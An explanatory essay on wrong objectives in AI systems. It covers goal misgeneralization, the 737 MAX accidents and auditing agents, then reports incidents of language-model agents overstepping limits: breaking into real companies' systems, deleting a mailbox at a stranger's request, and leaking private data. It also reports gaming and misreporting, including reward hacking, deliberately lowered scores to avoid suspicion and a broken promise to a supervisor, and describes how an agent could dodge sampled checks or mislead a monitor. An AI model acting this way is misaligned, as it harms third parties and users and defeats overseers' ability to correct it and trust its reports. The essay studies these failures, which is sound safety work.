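A wrong picture of the world is also harder to distinguish from a wrong objective than the table suggests. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) describes self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The cars' objective of not hitting obstacles was fine, but their model didn't include the fact that a bird moves if a car edges forward. Engineers fixed the problem by adding that knowledge. The paper also attributes a second example, a car that drives fast through puddles and soaks pedestrians, to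 the limits of the car's model. But a car that predicts the splash perfectly will still drive through the puddle if its objective includes only travel time, so preventing this requires an objective that also penalizes soaking pedestrians.

More capability can make a wrong objective more harmful, as with the disk agent that learns where the large backups are. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains this using a system that plans with two models, one that predicts what each action leads to and one that scores the results. Better predictions reduce blunders, but they also help the system plan towards the wrong goal if the scores are biased.

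It would be convenient if one could recognise a wrong objective from the pattern of mistakes alone. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) proposes a measure that goes some way towards this. It splits a model's error into two terms:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. Suppose the administrator wants 50 GB of old files removed. One agent removes 80 GB every time, so its bias is 30, its variance is 0 and its mean squared error is 30², or 900. Another removes 80 GB on half its runs and 20 GB on the other half. It removes 50 GB on average, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 900, which gives the same total error. *The Hot Mess of AI* associates bias with pursuit of the wrong objective, and variance with failures that resemble industrial accidents.

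The measure helps distinguish an erratic agent from a consistent one, but consistency doesn't prove that a system has a wrong objective. The software in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents was consistent, in that it would issue the same command every time it received the same false reading.

### The 737 MAX accidents

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, was already steep. Boeing added a program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to compensate. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), if the flaps were in, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. The pilots could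 reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would act again five seconds later if the measured angle stayed high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds and the crew brought it back up. MCAS later did this more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each push, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. A different crew had met the same problem on the aircraft's previous flight. They disconnected the stabiliser's motor, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely.

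On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The recorder data suggest that this crew also disconnected the motor, but the nose was still heavy and they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have reconnected it. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll of the two accidents to 346.

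Investigators disagree about whether the second crew could have saved the aircraft and what was wrong with the sensor, but neither dispute affects how MCAS responded to the sensor's reading. According to FlightGlobal, the Ethiopian inquiry suggested that the aircraft was "unrecoverable", while the NTSB held that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in place at the time. The Ethiopian inquiry considered the sensor defective, while the NTSB thinks a bird probably broke it.

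An angle-of-attack sensor that reads 20 or 59 degrees too high has a component fault. MCAS itself executed correctly, but on false data. If the angle of attack had really been that high, lowering the nose would have been the right response.

MCAS was correct in the sense that it did what its code specified, but a designer can still say that its design was wrong. Boeing had also written broader requirements for it, including that it "shall not interfere with dive recovery". *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, concluded that MCAS failed to meet this requirement in both accidents. Boeing's engineers had come close to finding the problem. One asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. When another asked in June 2016 what would happen with a faulty reading,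 a colleague answered that MCAS "shuts down immediately", which it did not do on either flight.

The rule about flaps, autopilot, angle and the five-second wait explains the repeated nose-down commands, so there is no need to attribute an objective to MCAS. A system with an objective such as "keep the nose down" would have looked for another way to lower the nose when the crew disconnected the motor. MCAS had no other way and didn't look for one. A correct angle reading would also have stopped it at once, so the obvious remedy was to compare two sensors, as the version on the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker did. This remedy doesn't change the purpose of MCAS.

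The accidents are still relevant to machines with wrong objectives because they show how a human check can fail. Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to notice an unwanted MCAS command and respond quickly. Boeing tested this by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would and watching how pilots coped, but it didn't simulate the false sensor reading that could cause such a command. On the real flights, that reading also set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The NTSB found that none of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed.

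The probability that an error occurs and the person misses it is

P(error and miss) = P(error) × P(miss, given the error)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the software goes wrong on one flight in a million and that pilots in the simulator fail to respond in time in one test out of a hundred. Multiplying the two rates gives one accident in 100 million flights. But if the cause of the software's error also distracts the pilots so badly that they fail half the time, the rate is one in two million, 50 times higher. The software and the pilots could each have passed their own tests, but multiplying the two rates would still be a mistake because it assumes the failures are independent.

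### What a check can miss

The same mistake affects people who check an agent's work afterwards. Suppose the disk agent takes 10,000 actions in a month and 100 of them are harmful. The administrator checks one in ten at random and recognises harm when she sees it, so she finds about 10 harmful actions and multiplies by ten to estimate the total correctly at about 100. The number she finds has a standard deviation of about 3, so she will usually find between 4 and 16 and estimate between 40 and 160, which is accurate enough for her to see that she has a problem.

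Now suppose that half the actions happen by day and half by night, and that all the harmful ones happen at night. She still makes 1,000 checks, but only 50 of them are on night-time actions. That is 1% of the night-time total, so on average she finds one harmful action. If she multiplies by ten as before, she estimates 10 harmful actions when there were 100.

In general, let H be the number of harmful actions, r the share of all actions she checks and q the share of harmful actions she checks. She finds qH of them on average and divides by r, so her average estimate is

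H × q/r

This is right when q equals r, as it does on average in a random sample. Here q is 1% and r is 10%, so the estimate is a tenth of the true number.

The agent need not be strategic for harm to collect where the administrator rarely looks. It may do its largest deletions at night because the server is quiet then, taking no account of the fact that she works during the day. The 737 MAX accidents had the same structure, though no schedule was involved, because the condition that produced the wrong command also made the pilots worse at catching it.

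Without strategy, however, she can correct the estimate fairly easily. She can check day and night at the same rate, or keep her present schedule and count each harmful action she finds at night as 100, because she checks only one in a hundred then. Weighting gives the right answer on average, but it is imprecise with so few night-time checks. She has about a 36% chance of finding no harmful actions in 50 checks, and her weighted estimate for the night would then be zero.

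A strategic agent can undo the correction. If she moves her checks to the night, it moves the harmful deletions to the day. If it can tell which actions she will check, it can make q zero, and she will find nothing however many she checks. Her best defence is to check actions at random so that the agent can't predict them, but that works only if she can also recognise a harmful action. An agent that renames a backup folder "temporary files" before deleting it gets past a reviewer who checks the deletion but reads only the folder's name.

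A count of failures is weaker evidence about a strategic agent than about a faulty component, because the agent can behave differently when it is being inspected. Ten thousand hours without a failure are strong evidence that a valve is reliable, since inspection doesn't change how a valve behaves.

### Is a wrong objective just another design fault?

A sceptical engineer could accept all of this and still see no need for a separate category. In this view, whoever told the disk agent to maximise free space when the real aim was a healthy server wrote a bad specification, much as Boeing's engineers produced a program that failed the company's own requirements. Engineers have always dealt with systems that do the wrong thing because someone asked for it. The remedy is to write a better specification and test the system against it, and talking about what the machine "wants" only obscures who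 made the mistake.

When a program that follows written rules pursues the wrong objective, the fault is usually in its specification. A system that learns can acquire the wrong goal even when the specification is right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more of it.

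Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and everything else is worth nothing, so the reward matches the intended goal exactly. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, because it had learned something closer to "go right" than "get the coin".

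This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. To define it, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of what the agent does. Let τ be a record of its behaviour, p_agt(τ) the probability of that record if the agent is pursuing some reward, and p_dev(τ) its probability if the agent is a "device" that follows a fixed policy without optimising anything. Each is an average over many possible rewards or policies. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the new environment,

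p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average, and the true reward is low.

This is close to the sense in which a disk agent has an objective and the nut program hardly needs one. MCAS would presumably count as a device. The second condition is the weak point because, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, Langosco and colleagues don't formally define a low reward. This omission hardly matters for an agent that runs past its coin, but it would matter for a disk agent that does a mediocre job.

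Another experiment shows how pursuing the wrong objective differs from ordinary incompetence. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, studied an agent that earned points by visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it could learn in training by following an expert. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed the partner skilfully and kept losing points, although it could see its losses. It scored worse than if it had done nothing, which would have earned about 0 or 1.

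Shah and colleagues also show how growing competence can reveal a wrong goal. They rewarded an agent for chopping trees and kept the reward the same throughout. The trees grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was bad at chopping, getting better at it served both the goal of chopping sustainably and the goal of chopping as fast as possible. Once it was good, it usually destroyed the whole forest, then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned restraint.

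The engineer can fairly reply that a learned goal still comes from design choices. In CoinRun, somebody chose to put the coin at the end of every training level. When Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in just 2% of the levels, the agent did far better at pursuing the coin. Shah and colleagues had a similar result with an agent that collected too many shields after it had destroyed all the monsters. It had trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem.

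*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) strengthens this answer by comparing two training objectives. The usual one maximises the average score over all training levels. The alternative minimises the worst expected regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and is somewhere unusual in one level out of 1,000, where an agent that always runs to the end misses it. The agent averages 9.99 points instead of 10, so training on the average has almost nothing to correct. But its regret on the unusual level is 10, so training on the worst case has a large error to correct.

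The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately achieves the first objective but not when it approximately achieves the second. In simple grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods were also more resistant to the problem, although they didn't always find the policy that the theory calls for. An engineer can fairly conclude that the choice of training method affects the goal a system learns.

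A design choice can allow a system to learn a wrong goal that nobody specified. According to Shah and colleagues, which of several goals a system learns depends partly on the model's built-in tendencies and partly on chance, such as the random numbers with which training starts. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. If the designer had meant "find lines", there would be no error in the reward to correct, because every line in training was yellow and the agent never had to choose between colour and shape. Designers can't vary every feature that might matter, and they may not notice that two of them always occur together.

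The two problems can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then generalise badly from it. If the administrator's supplier rewarded the disk agent for free space, and the largest folder in training was always safe to delete, the agent might learn to delete the largest folder. Correcting the reward for future training wouldn't change the goal this agent had already learned.

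The engineer is therefore right about responsibility. A developer who deploys an agent with a wrong goal has made or accepted a design error, whether or not anyone wrote the goal down, and "the machine wanted it" is no better an excuse than "the sensor broke". But if "design fault" means anything a better design could have prevented, it covers every row of the table. A term that broad doesn't help anyone decide what to do after the exports folder disappears, because new tools, better information, clearer instructions, different training and unpredictable checks address different problems.

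The narrower distinction also affects what counts as evidence. Under the definition in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with a misgeneralized goal behaves in training exactly as an agent with the intended goal would, so more tests of the same kind can't distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues learned what their agent was pursuing only when they moved the coin. The administrator can run a similar test on a copy of the server by making the folder that payroll needs the largest one and making sure the agent knows that payroll needs it. If the agent still deletes the folder, missing information is no longer a good explanation. If it leaves the folder alone, that is reassuring, unless the agent can tell that the server is a copy.

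## What happens when language-model agents misread intent or pursue a proxy?

The disk agent is a made-up example, but researchers now have detailed records of real agents that served the wrong person, gamed their tests or broke into strangers' computers to finish a task. In some of these cases a setting was also wrong or a tool was missing, so it takes some work to tell how much of the harm those faults caused.

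### Serving the wrong person

The disk agent takes orders from one administrator, but real agents often receive messages from many people. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who controlled its permissions, but other people could write to it by chat or email. The agents could run commands and edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions.

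A researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed, then let slip that a secret existed, and the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It eventually proposed resetting its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher approved, and did so again when Ash double-checked. The reset destroyed Ash's email setup, which its owner then had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

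Ash followed the procedure for level 5 on the ten-level scale and asked for approval twice. But the researcher who approved the reset had no authority over Ash, and Ash's owner found out only after the damage was done. The scale refers to "the human" as if there were only one, so the reset was at level 5 for the researcher but at level 7 or higher for the owner.

The setup lacked a deletion tool. With one, Ash would probably have deleted one email instead of wrecking the account. The harm would have been much smaller, but Ash would still have deleted something from its owner's mailbox because a stranger asked. *Agents of Chaos* attributes the reset to a lack of common sense, saying Ash didn't grasp that its owner would lose the use of the email system. If so, the failure was a factual mistake. But Ash's use of the word "nuclear" suggests that it had some idea of the damage, and a better forecast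 would have helped only if Ash had given the owner's interests more weight than the researcher's.

In another case, the researchers filled the mailbox of an agent called Jarvis with emails containing a fictional owner's Social Security number, bank details and medical information. Jarvis refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number contained in an email, but sent the entire email, including the number, when asked for that instead. The agent Ash gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails after he claimed to be short of time, and then the text of nine that had nothing to do with him. The email software found and sent exactly what the agents requested, so a check for faults would have found none. The owners had no chance to object before the messages went out.

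*Agents of Chaos* can't show how often this happens, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and kept testing until something failed, and because the agents ran on early software with many bugs. Most of the time the agents asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously, and Ash's mistake was to ask the wrong person.

### Tasks with no stated limits

Even when it is clear whose task it is, the instructions may not specify the limits on what the agent may do. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a secret, called a flag, on a target machine. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. They also didn't specify which systems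 the model was allowed to access.

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a flag in the chat application of a fictional company. After getting nowhere for most of the session, it searched more widely and found a real company with a nearly identical name. The model broke in, downloaded user data and deleted a user's account. It had not mistaken the company for part of a simulation. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the record of the session and paused it at various points to question the model, it said that the company was real in 89% of its answers and that it was authorised to access the company's system in 75%. When they asked who had granted the authorisation, it acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted.

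Anthropic also reran key moments of the session to measure how often the model considered questions its instructions left open. The model's reasoning mentioned who owned the system or whether the model had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. The researchers then edited the session record to see what would stop the model.

| Change to the record | Reruns in which the model acted on the real company's system |
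|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the company was real and years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it reading only |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

This is roughly what one would expect from misread intent. Giving the model more information about the world made almost no difference, because it had already identified the company as real, but telling it what it was allowed to do made a large difference. Still, the misreading was convenient, since the model had run out of ideas on its assigned target, and it abandoned the misreading after one pointed question. An agent can misread its instructions partly because the misreading lets it continue working.

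Whether an agent should stop and ask depends on the cost of the question. Let p be the probability that the agent has misread the request, L the loss if it has, and c the cost of interrupting someone. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

pL > c

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the disk agent has the wrong folder, and that deleting the wrong folder would lose the administrator 1,000 minutes of work. The expected loss is 50 minutes, so the agent should ask a question that takes her two minutes to answer. But if its training had penalised each question as heavily as an hour of lost work, it would delete the folder without asking.

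Developers penalise questions because users find too many of them annoying. Anthropic trained two versions of another model, Claude Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and was rewarded on them only if it accepted failure. The other was trained without these tasks and was penalised for unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the impossible tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. Since the versions differed in both respects, the comparison doesn't show how much harm the penalty on questions did, if any.

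Asking also doesn't help if nobody answers. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it. The command to end the task didn't work because Anthropic's test software was also misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times during the session. Between attempts, it looked for other ways to continue and broke into an unrelated third party's machine.

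This incident owes more to a fault than the others do, since a working stop command might well have prevented it. *Agents of Chaos* mentions a six-level scale by Mirsky (2025) on which agents at the middle levels differ in whether they can recognise that a task is beyond them and hand control to a person. Opus 4.6 did recognise it, but there was nobody to take over. Still, a model that cannot quit can take no further action, and the broken command doesn't explain why Opus 4.6 treated a stranger's machine as part of the exercise without ever questioning whether it had permission.

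### Passing the test instead of doing the task

Programming is a natural place to look for proxy objectives because developers want working software but usually measure success by whether the code passes a set of tests. A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score by exploiting the tests without doing the task as intended.

By June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, had seen reward hacking often enough to warn about it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in the scoring code or interfered with the set-up of a task to get impossibly high scores. METR found that the models showed awareness that their behaviour went against users' intentions, and disavowed cheating when asked about it. It therefore rejects the explanation that they didn't understand what users wanted. If misunderstanding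 were the cause, the models should have improved once they understood the request.

Clearer instructions may not help much either. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a reward-hacking rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The increase could easily be chance. If each prompt had been run 20 times, for example, the difference would be 16 runs against 19. But the request didn't solve the problem, whereas the operator's message to Opus 4.7 stopped it every time.

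How easily people notice a proxy depends on how it affects the output. MIRI describes a case at OpenAI in which a reward model, a program that scores outputs during training, gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models learned to mention creatures, OpenAI used their outputs to train new models, and several models ended up mentioning creatures far too often. Any user could see that something was wrong, but a program that passes its tests because of a bug in the scoring code looks successful unless somebody reads the code.

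Models can deliberately lower their scores to avoid attention. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case, documented by Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Cheating has continued in newer models. The paper also reports that in METR's June 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same software.

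These agents worked unattended and submitted a result, which is about level 7. Requiring approval before submission, as at level 5, would add little protection if the approver saw only that the tests had passed.

These cases usually involve a bug in the scoring code, and fixing it removes that particular exploit. The model's tendency to look for exploits is a harder problem. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) examined this tendency with four games, each with a different kind of loophole. In one, the score was only a proxy for the real goal, and in another the model could tamper with its reward. Language models trained on the games by reinforcement learning often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Training may therefore explain why a model takes advantage of a bug that makes cheating possible.

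### When the grader and the users disagree

A model that cheats on tests may have learned a few specific tricks, or it may have learned to pursue whatever earns a high score. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the broader tendency reward-seeking. They define it by how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its work. A reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that pursues what its developers intend as long as the grader rewards what they want, so reward-seeking is as hard to detect as the CoinRun agent's goal was before the coin moved.

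Højmark and colleagues couldn't simply move the coin, so they changed what the model believed. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, and trained one copy of a model on documents according to which the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI had behaved, so the model had nothing to imitate. The measure is then the difference between the two copies:

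gap = R(grader wants single, leadership wants double) − R(grader wants double, leadership wants single)

R is the share of programs written mostly with single quotation marks. If the first copy uses them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero. (For their main results, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds, so that a style that is already very common or very rare can still register a change.)

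The two parties must have opposing preferences. In early trials the researchers instilled only one party's preference at a time, and models tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test and choose the answer it thought the testers wanted.

They applied the method to four saved versions (checkpoints) from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run targeted capabilities and included no safety training, so these were not the models OpenAI sold. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether against users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law. The gaps changed comparatively little when the grader was not involved. The increase was clear on short programming problems but smaller and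 less certain on some other tasks.

A further test involved honesty, which matters more than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, which it needed to complete the task. The documents now set honesty against task completion.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards completing the task | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
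|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. When the late checkpoint had learned that honesty was rewarded, it kept its promise almost every time, so a developer who tested it only under that condition would have found it more honest than the early checkpoint.

The supervisor in this test had formal authority to forbid the tool, and the model agreed in writing not to use it, then used it anyway. In one published example, the model didn't disclose this afterwards. The supervisor would have seen the promise and the finished task, and would have had to read the record of the model's actions to discover the breach. The tool worked as designed, and in that example the model described its own action as deception in its reasoning, so neither a malfunction nor a misunderstanding explains the breach.

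Højmark and colleagues found a similar effect in models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks the models could pass by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The fake documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than those specific exploits.

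The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the method alters the model. In December 2026, vigji tried to replicate the result in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* using Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, but the effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous, since the model might not be a reward-seeker or the documents might not have worked. For now, it is reasonable to conclude that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking but doesn't always do so.

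### Why varied training might make this worse

A model's habit of thinking about its grader can spread during training even though nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how, using a very simple simulated system trained with a reward that depended only on the quality of an action. Actions could also have a second trait, which had no effect on reward but was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. It couldn't spread if no action had it to begin with.

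The study describes this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 for an attempt that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, so its average z̄ is the share of attempts with the trait, and Δz̄ is the change in that share. Training gives each attempt a weight w, and the average weight is w̄. The covariance, Cov, is positive if attempts with the trait tend to get more weight.

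Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 20 of 100 attempts. Those attempts earn 0.9 points on average and the other 80 earn 0.6, so the overall average is 0.66. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the share that involves reasoning about the grader rises from 20% to 0.2 × 0.9/0.66, or about 27%. The equation gives the same increase, 0.048/0.66, or about 7 percentage points. The share keeps rising each time the step is repeated, as long as those attempts still earn more.

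*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose, for example, that training consists of 10,000 attempts. If they are split evenly among 10 kinds of task, the model gets 1,000 attempts to learn the right approach to each. If they are split among 1,000 kinds, it gets only 10 attempts at each, which may not be enough. But a habit of working out what the grader will reward gets practice in all 10,000 attempts, so variety gives it an advantage over skills that work on only one kind of task.

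In the toy model, even a habit that is very rare at first comes to dominate if training is diverse enough. The boundary is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, which means that it has roughly the form

D = c × p^(−k)

where D is the diversity at which reward-seeking takes over, p is its initial probability, and c and k are positive constants. Each tenfold fall in p therefore multiplies the required diversity by the same factor, 10^k.

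Most arguments about which traits will spread in training are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a formal framework for comparing and testing these arguments. Their Trait Selection Decomposition quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, and they checked it on several training set-ups.

The toy model's prediction is awkward because varied training was also the remedy for the CoinRun agent. Moving the coin around removes a narrow proxy such as "go right", but not "do whatever the grader rewards", because an agent with that goal earns the reward wherever the coin is.

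The prediction still needs a direct test on large models, because the o3 experiment compared different amounts of training rather than uniform and varied training. Varied training should also favour careful reasoning and arithmetic, which, like reward-seeking, are useful across many tasks. The outcome therefore depends on which general strategy a model finds first and how much reward that strategy earns.

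### Explaining away the evidence

In the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet and published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. The model then got into a real company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that the internet around it was a simulation.

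When Anthropic first reported on three of the incidents in July, it called them closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have attacked real systems that they believed were simulated. In September it withdrew that account. It still said the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, but it now also blamed the models for biased reasoning, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real, and for pursuing the task recklessly.

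To test for bias, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the session history. The copies judged 79% of it to be a sign that the systems were real. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps. The model could therefore recognise the evidence but mostly failed to do so during the task.

The test for recklessness gave the model stronger signs that the system was real, just as it was about to commit to its plan. This raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its intended environment in about 45% of reruns. Mistaken beliefs alone are hard to square with this result, since more accurate beliefs should have changed the behaviour. But evidence that the system was real did have some effect. When one line of output stated outright that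 a machine was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Instructions also worked on Mythos 5, but their effect weakened as the model took more turns. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model from touching others in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since. A limit stated at the start of a run that lasts many hours may therefore have little effect by the end.

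The fourth model, an internal one used for research, behaved somewhat better. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the internet while looking for it. After long testing whether the internet was real, the model wrongly concluded that it was a replica and broke into an outside system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. That may have been luck, because in reruns from the same point it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. But when the researchers told the model it could end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up in every rerun that started around the time its target disappeared.

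The misconfiguration best explains how these models reached real systems, and it is reason enough to isolate future tests properly, but it doesn't explain what the models did once they were there. A separate incident supports this. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

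The four incidents were closest to level 8, where the machine acts and tells the person if asked. The sessions ran for between 10 and 34 hours with nobody approving individual steps. Transcripts recorded every action for anyone who looked, but for a long time nobody did. The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. Anthropic missed it in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, and later extended the search to about 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

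Anthropic ran the transcripts through an automated monitor, a language model that flags dangerous behaviour by agents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Claude Code's automatic screening would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that session looked like an ordinary security exercise.

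Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. Even so, an explanation that the model gave openly misled the monitor. Some weak signs suggested that this explanation was incomplete. In follow-up questioning, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that they were private, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, and it has arranged for METR to investigate independently. It is a separate question whether behaviour like this shows that the models have goals in any deeper sense.

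Training on flawed tasks may have contributed to what Mythos 5 did, though Anthropic did not find a single root cause. In a simulated exercise that a model could complete only by attacking the AI platform Hugging Face, none of Anthropic's production models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that learning to exploit badly designed tests can lead to much more serious behaviour.

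Newer models seem to take harmful actions less often. Anthropic built a simulated version of the security exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the result doesn't show what they would do if they mistook a real system for a simulation.

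## Do language-model agents have goals, and can they act strategically?

Calling a program an agent doesn't establish that it has goals of its own. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds that the word still has no standard definition. It quotes OpenAI, for which agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, for which the language model must direct its own process and use of tools. Neither definition requires an agent to have its own goals. In Lassiter and Bent's survey, goal-directed behaviour and autonomy are two of five dimensions along which a system can be more or less of an agent, so a system could score high on autonomy and low on goal-directed behaviour.

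The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance offers a practical way to decide whether a system has goals. As *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises it, a system is an agent if it is useful to understand its behaviour as an attempt to optimise an objective. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees predicts its behaviour correctly. But the objective adds nothing, because the thermostat's rule, "heat below 20 and stop above it", is just as short and gives the same predictions. Similarly, the engineer who wrote an autopilot's rule for holding a heading gains little by attributing an objective to it, though a passenger who has never seen the rule will find the objective more useful. Nobody has a readable rule for a language-model agent, so attributing an objective to it is often the only practical way to predict what it will do.

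Whether a system has an objective therefore depends partly on what the observer knows. The observer may also mistake a lucky effect for an objective. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very effective at reducing the flow of water, but it has no objective.

### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. This causal test excludes the rock, which would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

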